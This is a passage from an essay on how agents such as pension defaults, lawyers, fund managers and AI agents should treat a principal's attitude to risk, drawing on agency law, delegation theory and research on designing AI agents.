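These figures are a historical illustration, not a forecast. Clatterbuck and colleagues think even an unsophisticated investor could grasp each portfolio's basic risk from them. They also point out that the experts who designed the menu limited its range by including no portfolio that is all stocks or all bonds.

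Knowing a portfolio's worst past loss is especially useful to someone who knows how much she can afford to lose. The 63-year-old client had $200,000 and needed $160,000 for her mortgage. A repeat of the worst loss would leave her with $172,000 in the conservative portfolio, about $135,000 in the moderate one and $111,000 in the aggressive one, so only the conservative portfolio would still cover the mortgage. Her sister, who would accept a loss of only 10%, would find all three too risky. But if she kept 30% of her money in cash and put the rest in the conservative portfolio, she would lose just under 10% in the same fall. The standard chart for pension savers doesn't have to include a worst loss, which makes this kind of check harder.

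The figures are less helpful to a saver trying to apply her own attitude to risk. The worst loss in 45 years was 44.4%, but she can't tell how likely a loss like that is to happen again or how much worse the next one could be. Standard deviation, a measure of how widely the returns varied, gives her some idea of the ordinary ups and downs if she knows how to use it. The returns aren't adjusted for inflation, which averaged about 4% a year over the period, and the table has no row for fees.

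Suppose, very roughly, that each portfolio is equally likely to return one standard deviation more or less than its annual figure next year. The conservative portfolio would gain 17.2% or lose 1.0%, the moderate one would gain 25.0% or lose 6.2%, and the aggressive one would gain 30.5% or lose 10.5%. A saver with r(p) = p², who gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.25, would value them at about 3.6%, 1.6% and −0.3%, and would choose the conservative portfolio. A mildly cautious saver who gave a 50% chance a weight of 0.45 would value them at 7.2%, 7.8% and 8.0%, and would choose the aggressive one. Only people whose weight is between 0.40 and about 0.44 would rank the moderate portfolio first. A saver who picks it because the middle option feels safe may therefore be choosing a portfolio that doesn't suit her own attitude to risk.

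Schwab's example also shows what $10,000 would have grown to, and these amounts don't match its other figures. It gives $892,028 for the aggressive portfolio, but $10,000 growing at 10.0% a year for 45 years would reach about $729,000. Few savers would check this, so they depend on whoever prepares the menu to get it right.

### Savers who never choose

Many savers do not choose from the menu. In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published a study of a large American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its 401(k) plan automatically. Unless employees chose otherwise, the company put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a very safe investment similar to cash. Participation rose to 86%, from 49% among people hired the year before. About 60% of the participants hired under the new system kept both the 3% rate and the money market fund, a combination that only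 about 1% of participants hired the year before had chosen.

Some of the new participants would not have joined without automatic enrolment, so they may have had no other plan in mind. But they can't account for everyone who kept the full default, because roughly 52% of all the new employees did so and automatic enrolment had raised participation by 37 percentage points. If the two groups of employees were otherwise alike, at least 15% of the new employees would have joined anyway and chosen something else. Madrian and Shea suggested that people put off the decision, and that some took the default as advice from the company.

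The effect of a default fades slowly. In a 2004 study of several companies, Madrian and colleagues found that about 80% of automatically enrolled participants started with both the default contribution and the default fund, and that half still had both after three years. More recent work suggests that defaults change total saving less than economists had thought. James Choi and colleagues estimated in 2024 that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6% of income, partly because people withdraw money when they change jobs. But the default fund can still determine how much risk people take with the money they leave invested.

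Employers used to choose cash-like defaults partly because they feared being sued over losses. Congress changed the law in 2006, and the Department of Labor's *Default Investment Alternatives Under Participant Directed Individual Account Plans* (2007) explains the resulting rule. If a saver gives no instructions, the law treats her as having exercised control over the money in an approved default fund, which gives the employer the same kind of protection as if she had picked the fund herself. The employer must still choose and monitor the fund prudently, notify her in advance and every year, and let her move her money elsewhere.

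Approved defaults include target-date funds, which hold mostly stocks when a saver is young and move towards bonds as she approaches retirement. Cash-like funds generally qualify only for the first 120 days. The law treats the saver as having chosen the default, even though the rule expressly exempts a target-date fund's managers from considering her individual risk tolerance or other preferences.

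Keeping the default fund is very weak evidence of consent. A saver who read the notice, compared the funds and kept the default has accepted its risk, but her account looks exactly the same as that of someone who threw the notice away and never accepted the risk. The study by Madrian and Shea gives good reason to think that many savers are in the second group, because similar people chose differently when they had to choose for themselves. If an agent needs a person's agreement to take risks with her money, the fact that she kept the default is not enough to show that she agreed.

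A default can still be good for people who never chose it. In *What Drives Investors' Portfolio Choices?*, Taha Choukhmane and Tim de Silva compare savers whose plans had different default funds, and estimate what savers wanted from the cases in which they moved away from the default. They conclude that 94% of savers would hold stocks if choosing took no effort, and that savers would generally hold less in stocks as they got older. A target-date fund matches those preferences much more closely than a money market fund does. Olivia Mitchell and Stephen Utkus also found that adding target-date funds to pension menus led savers to hold more stocks, less cash and less of their own employer's shares. Holding less employer stock helps savers whatever their attitude to risk, because someone who owns a lot of it could lose her job and her savings together.

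This defence rests on savers' welfare, so it depends on the quality of the fund. It would not have justified the money market default for a 25-year-old, however many notices the company sent her. The right to leave also matters more than the notice, because it lets the minority who want something different get it easily.

But an age-based default can be wrong for people with unusual circumstances. Suppose the 63-year-old with the mortgage had her $200,000 in a target-date fund that held half its money in stocks, as is common two years before retirement. If the stocks lost half their value and the rest lost nothing, she would have $150,000, $10,000 less than she owes. Her employer knows her age but has no duty to ask whether she has a mortgage.

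## Lawyers and fund managers: reserved decisions and limits on risk

When the other side in a lawsuit offers to settle, the client must choose between a certain sum and a trial that might bring her more or nothing. Her lawyer is not allowed to make that choice for her. She will almost certainly know that she is making a choice about risk, whereas a saver who leaves her money in a default fund may never notice that she has made one.

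This rule comes from the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most American states have adopted with changes. Rule 1.2(a), quoted in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), requires a lawyer to follow the client's decisions about the aims of the case, including whether to settle, and to consult the client about how to pursue them. In a criminal case the client also decides how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify, according to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.2 Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority*. New Hampshire leaves this list out of its rule. According to a note in the New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.2. Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority*, these decisions do belong to the client, but so will others, depending on the case.

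A client needs to know what is at stake to decide well, so a comment in Massachusetts's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.2* refers lawyers to Rule 1.4, on communication. Under the Model Rules' version of Rule 1.4, a lawyer must promptly tell the client about decisions that need her informed consent, and explain the case well enough for her to make them. The lawyer must normally pass on every settlement offer, unless the client has already said what she would accept or refuse.

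As with informed consent in medicine, the client applies her own attitude to risk, and nobody has to measure it. But the lawyer still makes many smaller decisions that affect the risk, such as which witnesses to call, and tells the client how likely they are to win.

### When the lawyer's fee depends on the result

Suppose a client has a 50% chance of winning $300,000 at trial and a 50% chance of getting nothing. The other side offers $100,000 to settle. Her lawyer works for a contingency fee, a share of whatever the client recovers (here one third), so the lawyer gets nothing if the client loses. The lawyer also bears the cost of her own work. She has dozens of similar cases, so her wins and losses largely even out and she can judge each case by its average payoff.

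| | Value of settling | Value of a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Client with r(p) = p² | $66,667 | $50,000 |
| Risk-neutral client | $66,667 | $100,000 |
| Lawyer, if a trial takes $10,000 of work | $33,333 | $40,000 |
| Lawyer, if a trial takes $30,000 of work | $33,333 | $20,000 |

If the trial work costs less than about $16,700, the lawyer would like to take a risk that the cautious client would refuse. If it costs more, the lawyer would rather settle, even if the client is risk-neutral and would do better on average at trial. This second conflict arises because the lawyer does all the extra work for a third of the extra money, and it doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk.

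The settlement rule lets the client decide in both cases, but the lawyer can still influence her decision through the odds he or she gives her. If the lawyer said the chance of winning was 60%, the cautious client would value a trial at 0.36 × $200,000 = $72,000 and turn the offer down. Any figure above about 58% would have the same effect. An optimistic lawyer could honestly overestimate the chance this way.

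### How often clients regret refusing an offer

Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008), in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, studied what happens when clients refuse to settle. The study covers 2,054 civil cases in California, reported between November 2002 and December 2005, in which settlement talks failed and a judge, jury or arbitrator decided the result. Kiser and colleagues compared each result with the last proposal each side had refused. They counted a refusal as an error if the result was no better than the proposal. The Contra Costa County Bar Association's *A Mediation Skills Workshop* reprints the study in full.

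Plaintiffs made an error in 61.2% of cases, at an average cost of $43,100. Defendants made one in only 24.3% of cases, but their errors cost an average of $1.14 million. In the other 14.5%, neither side made an error, because the award fell between the defendant's offer and the plaintiff's demand.

Before legal costs, a plaintiff who went by the average would have been right to refuse to settle. The averages that Kiser and colleagues publish for each group of cases imply that plaintiffs won about $536,000 on average after refusing offers averaging about $112,000. The 61% who made an error lost a fairly small amount by going to trial, while the other 39% gained about $1.16 million each on average.

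A cautious plaintiff might also have been right to refuse the offer. If she had faced a 61% chance of losing $43,100 and a 39% chance of gaining $1.16 million, refusing would have been worth about $138,000 to her under r(p) = p². That figure is too high for a typical case, because a few very large awards probably account for much of the average gain. Still, we can't conclude from a high error rate that plaintiffs or their lawyers took too much risk.

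Looking only at defendants' errors is also misleading. The last demands that defendants refused averaged about $667,000, so on average they paid $131,000 less at trial than if they had accepted, again before legal costs. Both sides could do better than the proposals they had refused because the average award lay between the average offer and the average demand. Both might have done better still with a compromise that neither proposed.

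Medical malpractice cases show most clearly why the error rate is a poor test. Plaintiffs made an error in 81% of them and won only 19.5%. But the average award, counting the cases they lost, was about $235,000, while the average offer was about $31,000. Many of these plaintiffs gave up very little by going to trial.

Kiser and colleagues point out that plaintiffs' error rates are high in some types of case where contingency fees are common, such as malpractice, and lower in contract disputes, at 44%, where such fees are uncommon. This is weak evidence that the fees cause bad decisions, because the study did not record how each lawyer charged, and contract plaintiffs won 63% of their cases, so they had less chance of making an error. In personal injury cases, where contingency fees are also common, plaintiffs' error rate was 53%, below the overall rate.

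A California law that was meant to make people more reasonable may have had the opposite effect. Under section 998 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure, a party that refuses a formal settlement offer and then does worse at trial may have to pay some of its opponent's costs. Plaintiffs made an error in 83% of cases when only the defendant had made a formal offer, compared with 61% when neither side had. Kiser and colleagues suggest that, by raising the stakes, the penalty may encourage people to gamble. Another possibility is that defendants' formal offers are more realistic and therefore harder to beat.

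The study also leaves out every case that settled, so it can't show how well clients decide in general. It can't separate the client's decision from the lawyer's advice either. Plaintiffs whose lawyers also worked as mediators made an error in 48.5% of cases, which suggests that advice matters even when the client has the final say, but these cases came from a longer period, 1985 to 2006, and may have differed in other ways.

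People also go to trial for reasons other than money. The mediator Jeff Trueman says that some lawyers whose decisions the study counts as errors would try the same cases again, because they define success differently. But the law professors Samuel Gross and Kent Syverud interviewed 735 lawyers for an earlier study of California trials, and only three gave a desire for vindication as the reason for a trial.

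Comparing lawyers' predictions with the results would better test whether clients get the information they need to decide. Kiser and colleagues cite an unpublished 1998 study in which lawyers' predictions of whether they would win were hardly better than chance. Lawyers on contingency fees were as confident as the others but won 42% of their cases, compared with 56% overall. If these results are typical, many clients follow their own attitude to risk but rely on the wrong odds.

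### When the instructions don't cover the case

A client can keep the settlement decision for herself because she knows it may come up. Most decisions are harder to foresee. Sitkoff (2013) argues that limiting an agent's discretion is not an adequate form of control, because a principal can rarely say what the agent should do in every situation that might arise. The law of agency deals with the situations that the principal's instructions don't cover.

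The Restatement (Third) of Agency is the standard summary of American agency law. Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency*, gives an agent authority to do what the principal has told him to do, expressly or by implication, and whatever else is necessary or incidental to her aims. Someone who agrees to drive a package across the country can buy gasoline at the principal's expense, but not a games console. His authority depends on how he reasonably understands her words and aims when he acts. If he knows what she means, he should follow that meaning. Otherwise, he should understand her as a reasonable person in his position would.

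Suppose a client tells an agent to put her money somewhere safe for a year. If he knows that by "safe" she means no chance of a loss, he has no authority to buy a bond fund, even if most people would call the fund safe. If he doesn't know this, he can probably rely on the word's ordinary meaning.

The same test applies within an explicit limit. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a principal who tells an agent to spend up to $100 on sending a document and to make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. UPS charges $95 and the Postal Service $75. If the mail has been unreliable lately, the agent can reasonably pay the extra $20 for UPS. If the agent spends $150, he may have to pay the $50 over the limit himself.

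The $100 limit doesn't settle how much she would pay to reduce the chance of a late delivery. An agent has good reason to choose UPS if he knows she hates risking a missed deadline, and less reason if he knows she would happily risk a delay to save $20, although her instruction to "make sure" still counts against the cheaper service. So even when a principal relies on explicit rules, her agent defers to some extent to her attitude to risk, because he has to use what he knows about her to fill the gaps in the rules.

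If the agent doesn't know the person's attitude to risk, he follows the instructions as a reasonable person would understand them. For an ordinary errand, this approach will often be much less cautious than Buchak's default.

*Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) explains why agency law gives so much weight to the principal's wishes. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Third Restatement, describes an agent as an "extension of the principal", whereas some other fiduciaries are substitutes who act in a person's best interests. The principal can give new instructions at any time, and the agent must interpret them in light of what the principal wants now. A trustee is normally a substitute, which helps explain why the trustee can follow an objective standard without asking how the beneficiary feels about risk.

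Section 8.09 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) requires an agent to stay within his authority and obey the principal's lawful instructions. An explicit instruction therefore counts for more than a guess about her attitude to risk. If a usually cautious client tells her agent to buy shares in a particular start-up, he can ask whether she is sure, but he can't refuse on the grounds that she would never have bought them in the past.

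The agent must also keep the principal informed. Section 8.11 requires him to make a reasonable effort to give her facts that he knows or should know she would want, or that matter to his duties, unless doing so would break a more important duty to someone else. An Ohio judgment about a property sale, reproduced in Hall Approved's *Mecklenborg v. Niehaus*, quotes the first Restatement's earlier version, which covers relevant information that "the principal would desire to have".

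This duty makes standing instructions safer. Suppose the cautious client in the lawsuit had told her lawyer to refuse anything below $75,000, which is what a trial was worth to her before the fee. If a key witness then changes his story and the chance of winning falls from 50% to 40%, a trial is worth only 0.16 × $300,000 = $48,000 to her. An offer of $60,000 would now be better for her than a trial, but a lawyer who simply followed the old instruction would refuse it. If the lawyer told her about the witness, she could change the instruction.

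Agency law is stricter about disloyalty than about risk. DeMott distinguishes an agreement about what the agent may do from consent to something that would otherwise breach his duties. The agreement can be general and leave many results unspecified, but consent must concern a specific act or type of act that the principal could expect. The agent must also first disclose all the facts that would reasonably affect her judgement. An agent who wants to sell his own shares to a client must therefore tell her much more than one who wants permission to invest boldly. The looser rule for agreements is a weakness if the client relies on disclosure to control risk, since a general permission can expose her to losses she never imagined.

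### A cap on the fund manager

A client who hands over her whole portfolio can't keep the important decisions for herself in the same way, because the manager may trade every day. She can instead limit the risk he takes, often by capping the share of the portfolio in stocks.

A standard formula in finance gives the share that suits an investor:

share in stocks = premium / (aversion × variance)

The premium is how much more stocks return than cash on average. The variance is the square of the volatility of stock returns. Aversion measures how strongly the investor dislikes variation in returns. It depends on how sharply her utility curve bends, so it combines her attitude to risk with how much each extra dollar matters to her.

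Suppose the premium is 5% and volatility is 18%, which makes the variance 0.0324. The client has a risk aversion of 4, so she wants 0.05 / (4 × 0.0324), or about 39%, in stocks. The manager has a risk aversion of 2 and would choose 77%.

To see what the difference costs her, compare each portfolio with cash:

yearly value to her = share × premium − ½ × aversion × variance × share²

With 39% in stocks, she earns an average of 1.93% a year more than cash, but the risk is as bad for her as losing 0.96% a year for certain. The portfolio is therefore worth 0.96% a year more to her than cash. With the manager's choice of 77%, the average gain is twice as large but the risk is four times as bad for her, so she is no better off than if she had kept everything in cash. Compared with holding 39%, the manager's choice is as bad for her as losing 0.96% a year, or about $9,600 on a portfolio of $1 million.

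A cap of 39% removes the whole loss. The manager still wants 77%, so he goes up to the cap, which is the level she would have chosen. She doesn't have to change his attitude to risk or even find out what it is.

The cap works this well only while the premium stays at 5%. If it changes and the cap doesn't, the results are as follows:

| Premium | Client wants | Manager wants | He holds under the cap | Yearly cost to her |
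|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 19% | 39% | 39% | 0.24% |
| 5% | 39% | 77% | 39% | 0 |
| 7.5% | 58% | 116% | 39% | 0.24% |

When the premium halves, the cap no longer helps her, because the manager would put only 39% in stocks without it. When the premium rises to 7.5%, the cap keeps her from holding as much in stocks as she would like, but she is still much better off than if the manager had borrowed to hold 116%, which would cost her about 2.2% a year. A fixed spending limit on an AI agent could become too loose or too tight in the same way.

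The client could write the formula into the mandate with her own aversion of 4, so that the limit changed with the premium. But nobody can observe the premium directly. If the manager estimates it, he can get the 77% he wants by doubling his estimate, just as a lawyer can get a trial by raising his estimate of the odds. An honest but optimistic manager would also set the limit too high. It would be more practical to review the cap regularly and require the manager to report when he thinks the premium has changed.

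### How much discretion to leave

Economists have studied how much freedom a principal should give an agent who knows more than she does but wants something different. Bengt Holmström developed the theory in his 1977 thesis and a 1984 paper. In his model, the principal decides in advance which actions the agent may take. The agent then learns something she doesn't know and picks the permitted action he likes best. She can't pay him according to what he picks.

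The client's problem fits this model. Suppose the premium is equally likely to be 2.5% or 5% and only the manager knows which. With no limit, he costs her 0.24% a year in the first case and 0.96% in the second, an average of 0.60%. A cap of 39% reduces the average to 0.12%. The best cap, 29%, is halfway between the two shares she might want and reduces it to 0.06%.

Under a cap of 29%, though, the manager always holds 29%, so she gets no benefit from what he knows. Their attitudes to risk differ so much that the smallest share he would choose is as large as the largest she would want. She might as well fix the share herself and save his fee, unless she needs him for something else.

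Discretion becomes useful if the manager's risk aversion is 3. He would choose 26% when the premium is low and 51% when it is high. With a cap of 39%, he still holds 26% when the premium is low, slightly more than the 19% she wants, but holds the 39% she wants when it is high. His choices cost her an average of only 0.01% a year. So a limit can partly substitute for matching attitudes, but it works better if the attitudes are fairly close. If an agent wants much more risk than his principal, the limits must be so tight that his knowledge is wasted.

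Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek generalised the theory in *Optimal Delegation* (2008). They found conditions under which the best rule is a single range of permitted actions, with a ceiling, a floor or both. The conditions hold if the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. In other cases the best rule may forbid some middling actions while allowing more extreme ones on either side.

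These results assume that the principal can enforce the limits and has a good idea of how the agent's preferences differ from hers. A client can see from a statement how much of her money is in stocks, but it is harder to check whether those stocks are unusually risky. If she limits only the share in stocks, a bold manager can stay within the limit and still take more risk than she wants.

An investor could also keep the decision and ask her fund manager for advice, as the client in a lawsuit does with her lawyer. The economist Wouter Dessein compared these arrangements in a 2002 paper. If the person keeps control, an agent whose preferences differ from hers has a reason to slant his advice. She then has to discount it, so some of his information is lost. Dessein found that handing over the decision is better if the difference in preferences is small compared with how much she doesn't know.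 This favours delegating daily trades, about which the investor knows very little. It gives less support to letting a lawyer decide whether to settle, since lawyer and client can have sharply different interests over a single large sum.

### Paying the manager to take the right risks

A client can also set the manager's pay so that the risk the manager would choose for himself also suits the client. Robert Wilson's *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968) examined how people with different attitudes to risk can share the results of a joint investment. In 1973, Stephen Ross applied similar mathematics to a principal and agent, and looked for fees that would lead both to rank risky options the same way.

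If people's aversion to a risk of a given number of dollars doesn't change with their wealth, each should bear a share of the gains and losses in proportion to how much risk they can tolerate. For small changes in wealth, a person's tolerance is roughly her wealth divided by her aversion. The client with $1 million and an aversion of 4 has a tolerance of $250,000. If the manager has $200,000 of his own and an aversion of 2, his tolerance is $100,000, so he should take 100/350, or about 29%, of every gain and loss compared with cash.

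Under this arrangement the manager puts about $540,000 of her money into stocks. He bears the risk on $154,000 and she bears it on the other $386,000, which is the 39% of her portfolio that she wanted. Neither would prefer a different total, so she doesn't need a cap. If the premium halves, he halves the amount in stocks because that is then best for both of them.

However, the arrangement demands a lot. If stocks fell 30% below cash, the manager would owe her about $46,000, nearly a quarter of his wealth. He must also be unable to undo the deal in his own account, for example by betting against the stocks he has bought for her. They must also agree on the odds, because an optimistic manager will buy too much stock even if his share is right. Wilson's and Ross's results also cover people whose risk tolerance grows with their wealth, but a fixed percentage works in general only if it grows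 at the same rate for both of them.

Paying the manager a small percentage of the results doesn't achieve this. If he took 1% of the gains and losses and cared only about his own money, he would want $15.4 million in stocks to get the same $154,000 of risk for himself. With $1 million to invest, he would put in everything he was allowed to. A fee that rewards gains but doesn't penalise losses is worse. Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain or lose $300,000, and the manager gets 20% of any gain. On average, he earns $30,000 and the client loses $30,000.

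The contingency fee has a related problem. The lawyer and client share the award but not the cost of the lawyer's work, so they could agree on the lawyer's share and still disagree about whether to accept the next settlement offer.

Even an ideal fee can't reproduce every attitude to risk. Wilson and Ross assumed that people maximise expected utility, so that some are more cautious than others because their utility curves differ. But the client with the $10,000 start-up bet (an even chance of $24,000 or nothing) is cautious because of her risk function. If a risk-neutral adviser took 30% of the gain or loss, he would expect to make $600 and would still want the bet. The client would bear the other 70%, and by her standards the bet would be as bad as losing $2,800 for certain, so she would still refuse. They would disagree whatever percentage he took.

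A fee that grew more slowly for large gains could make the adviser turn down that bet. But he would still be maximising his average fee, and nobody who maximises an average makes both of the common choices in Allais's example. A client who makes both can't design a fee that leads a risk-neutral adviser to choose as she would in every case. She can instead tell him what she wants, limit what he may do, or keep the decision for herself.

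## A proposal for AI agents: copy the user or offer a choice of tools

A client can't set her fund manager's attitude to risk, so she has to work around it with instructions, limits or fees. The developer of an AI agent can set the agent's attitude, and could in principle give every user an agent as cautious or as bold as she is. The fullest discussion of whether developers should do this is a 2024 report by Clatterbuck and colleagues, produced by the research organisation Rethink Priorities with a grant from OpenAI. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the answer, although many of the report's recommendations would add to developers' duties.

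The report starts from a definition by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, in which an AI assistant is aligned with a user if it benefits her, when she asks, in the way she expects. The assistant should therefore produce good outcomes, leave her in control and be predictable. These aims can conflict. For example, a cautious saver who approved every investment herself would probably choose the safe option each time, and would almost certainly retire with less money than if she had accepted some risk.

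### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models of what an AI agent is to its user, which pursue the three aims differently.

| | Proxy | Off-the-shelf tool |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Represents the user | Helps the user get a result |
| Attitude to risk | The user's own | Set or limited by the developer |
| Source of good outcomes | Acting as the user would | Best practice and research on what works |
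| Source of control | Calibration to the user | An informed choice between tools |
| Source of predictability | The user's knowledge of herself, and a close fit | The tool's track record |

The proxy model follows the deferential rule and fits the view that people care about risk for its own sake. The tool model fits the view that a risk attitude is only a strategy, and allows either the permissive or the required rule. Among human agents, Clatterbuck and colleagues count lawyers and personal assistants as representatives, but not doctors or travel agents. Makins would say that a doctor should still defer to the patient's attitude, so the case for copying someone's attitude doesn't depend entirely on being their representative.

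Developers also have options between the two models. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven degrees of influence over an agent's attitude, starting with the least:

1. Pure deference: the agent tries to predict what the user would do in each situation.
2. Deference with guardrails: the agent copies the user unless her attitude is unreasonable.
3. Adjustable default: the agent might start out risk-neutral and become slightly cautious with a cautious user.
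4. Demographic calibration: the agent uses an attitude that is common among people like the user.
5. Menu: the user picks from several agents with fixed attitudes.
6. Adjustment by context: the developer sets the attitude but varies it, for example by making a financial agent more cautious with large sums.
7. One fixed attitude for every user and every situation.

Several arrangements for human agents fit this list. A financial adviser under suitability rules practises something like deference with guardrails, since he follows the client's tolerance for risk until it exceeds what she can afford to lose. A target-date fund uses demographic calibration, because it sets its risk by the saver's age, and a 401(k) plan offers a menu. The user's say doesn't shrink at every step of the list, though, since a menu gives her some choice and demographic calibration gives her none.

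### Track records and responsibility

The tool model works only if users know what they are choosing. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a menu of travel assistants that book flights and cars, some more cautious than others. The developer would test each assistant in simulations or with trial users, then publish the percentage of flights missed, the average time spent in airports and the range of prices paid.

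Suppose the cautious assistant gets people to the airport three hours early and they miss 1 flight in 200, while the bold one gets them there one hour early and they miss 1 in 20. A risk-neutral traveller should choose the cautious assistant only if missing a flight is worse for her than about 44 hours of waiting. For a traveller with r(p) = p², the threshold is about 23 hours. Both travellers can choose well without telling the developer their attitudes to risk. Missed flights are also easier to understand than the standard deviation of a pension fund.

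A user would struggle to check the record from her own trips. Over 20 flights, she has a 9.5% chance of missing at least one with the cautious assistant and a 64% chance with the bold one, so one missed flight wouldn't prove that the developer had exaggerated. The developer can check the record against thousands of trips, and so could an outside auditor, which is a good reason for the third-party audits that Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest. They acknowledge that such records are harder to compile for proxies. Each proxy has a different attitude and may have made only a few dozen comparable decisions.

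Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that, after a bad result, an agent might also tell the user that the result had a 20% chance of happening and ask whether she still wants it to make decisions like that one. They expect her answer to reveal more about her attitude to risk than a simple rating of the result would. But she will already have borne the loss, and she may answer more cautiously than she would have before it.

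Experience with pensions suggests that not everyone will consult published records. Most automatically enrolled savers at first kept whatever fund their plan had chosen. If a travel app came with the bold assistant switched on by default, many cautious users would probably never compare it with the other one.

Users also need to know who is responsible for a bad result. Some philosophers fear a "responsibility gap", in which neither the developer nor the user controls what an autonomous agent does, and blaming the software makes no sense. Clatterbuck and colleagues respond with the philosopher Sven Nyholm's argument that an AI agent often acts together with the people supervising it. Similarly, if an adult sends an armed child to rob a bank and stands by to give orders, the adult bears most of the responsibility.

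On this account, responsibility depends largely on who supervises the system. In 2016 a Tesla in autonomous mode hit a truck and a Google self-driving car hit a bus. It could make sense to hold the person in the Tesla accountable if that person was told to watch the road and take over when necessary. Nyholm treats the person in Google's car as a passenger with no such duty, because Google's engineers monitored and updated the system. Google accepted some responsibility for the crash.

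Clatterbuck and colleagues want developers to say in advance what they will take responsibility for. They praise Google for promising to assume the legal risk of copyright claims against users of its Duet AI tool. A similar promise about risk would be harder to write, because an agent can apply the attitude the user chose and still lose her money. One workable rule would make the user responsible for results in line with the published record and the developer responsible for departures from it. A traveller who chose the bold assistant couldn't complain about one missed flight, but she could if its users were missing 1 in 10. The developer would also have to make sure the user could do any job it gave her, as Uber failed to do for the driver in its fatal test-car crash of 2018.

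Clatterbuck and colleagues also want limits on agents' attitudes to risk, because disclosure cannot make every attitude acceptable. They imagine a self-driving car that goes 30 mph over the speed limit because its passenger hates being late and speeding gives the best chance of arriving on time. An agent can be cautious about the result its user cares about while being reckless towards everyone else. The other drivers never saw the car's track record or agreed to its attitude to risk, so the developer has to protect them whatever the user wants.

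### Reasons to copy the user

The case for matching is strongest when other people take the agent's behaviour for the user's own. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings for a user, perhaps without revealing that it is an AI. If it is much bolder than she is, it represents her badly. Telling her about its boldness would not help the recipients, who may think she has decided to gamble on a difficult deal.

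Another reason is trust, since a cautious user may not trust an agent that takes large risks, and a bold user may lose patience with one that plays safe. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish trust from reliance with a story about Immanuel Kant, whose daily walks were supposedly so regular that people could set their clocks by them. Someone who did so without his knowledge could be disappointed if he stayed at home, but could hardly feel betrayed. A user whose scheduling app fails may well feel betrayed by the company, because it knew she was counting on it.

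An agent must be competent to deserve trust, and what counts as competent depends partly on the user's attitude to risk. An assistant that misses 1 flight in 20 may suit one traveller and be useless to another. But a traveller who chose that assistant from a menu that accurately listed each assistant's record could trust it as much as one that copied her own attitude to risk. Trust therefore requires an agent that suits the user, and a menu can often provide one.

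Clatterbuck and colleagues' last reason is that a mismatch harms users who mind risk for its own sake. A menu reduces this harm but can't remove it, because a few options will never fit everyone exactly.

Copying the user exactly is also difficult because a person can have more than one attitude to risk. A saver may be cautious about each investment and also cautious about how much she will have at retirement. If she rewards her agent every time it picks a safe investment, it will learn only the first kind of caution and make only safe investments, which may leave her with the small pension she was afraid of.

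Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards sorting users into broad risk classes, partly because they doubt that anyone can measure individual attitudes precisely. *Agentic Enterprise* (2025) makes a related proposal for business software, in which platforms would offer agents that differ in quality, price, and balance of risk and reward. Its example is a workplace where one person wants the newest AI model to impress colleagues and another prefers a proven one, preferences that would be hard to reconcile in a single agent. Different prices could make users' choices less informative, however, because someone might pick a bold agent only because the cautious one costs twice as much.

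### One user or ten thousand

A developer who sets an agent's attitude to risk sets it for every user. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whether the agent should act on behalf of the individual user or of those who control many agents, such as developers and regulators. She calls this the moral proxy problem, and shows that whether the agent should be cautious can depend on the answer.

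In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three and otherwise saves nobody. Thoma expects many human coordinators to choose the certain rescue, and finds this neither irrational nor immoral. But caution looks unreasonable if a developer has to fix the choice for 100 independent cases, because the cautious policy saves 100 people, while the risky one saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

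Her other example is a self-driving car that can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Over 100,000 such cases, staying would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. Thoma thinks many drivers would stay, to rule out killing two. Ordinary caution doesn't fully explain this, because a driver with r(p) = p² would change lanes. A driver who prefers to stay would have to give the 0.1% chance more than half as much weight as the 0.3% chance, or think it worse to steer into danger than to remain in it.

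The conflict is easiest to measure with money. Suppose an agent can take a bet with an even chance of gaining $200 or losing $100, once for each of 10,000 users, and the bets are independent. Each bet is worth $50 on average. The total gain has an expected value of $500,000 and a standard deviation of $15,000, so it will fall between $470,000 and $530,000 about 95% of the time, even though about half of the users will lose $100 each.

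For a user with r(p) = p², one bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25, so she would refuse it. If the developer had the same risk function and applied it to the total, the 10,000 bets would be worth about $491,500. The developer and the user can therefore be equally cautious and still disagree, because the developer is evaluating a total that nobody receives. If the developer instead calculates the bet's value to each user and then adds those values, as Mogensen recommends for choices that affect several people, the 10,000 bets are worth −$250,000.

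Repetition, however, makes a bet more attractive to a cautious person, as in Buchak's example of a hundred coin-flips. Here, even three bets in a row are worth about $9 to the user if she judges them together. An agent that makes hundreds of small decisions for someone can choose whatever has the best average outcome without departing from her attitude to risk, provided that she can withstand a run of losses. The conflict remains for rare and serious choices, such as selling a house.

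Sometimes a common design also benefits each user, as when self-driving cars coordinate to prevent traffic jams. But here a common policy exposes a user to a gamble she would have refused, and it doesn't improve her odds, because her bet doesn't depend on anyone else's.

### Whose view should the agent take?

Thoma finds reasons both for and against letting users decide. It is a fair way to treat people who reasonably disagree about risk. Users are also closer to the results and may feel responsible for harm their own agent caused, which is a heavy burden if the agent chose in a way they would never have accepted. But the developer settles thousands of choices at once, and to copy cautious users it would have to ignore that the combined result is almost certain to be worse.

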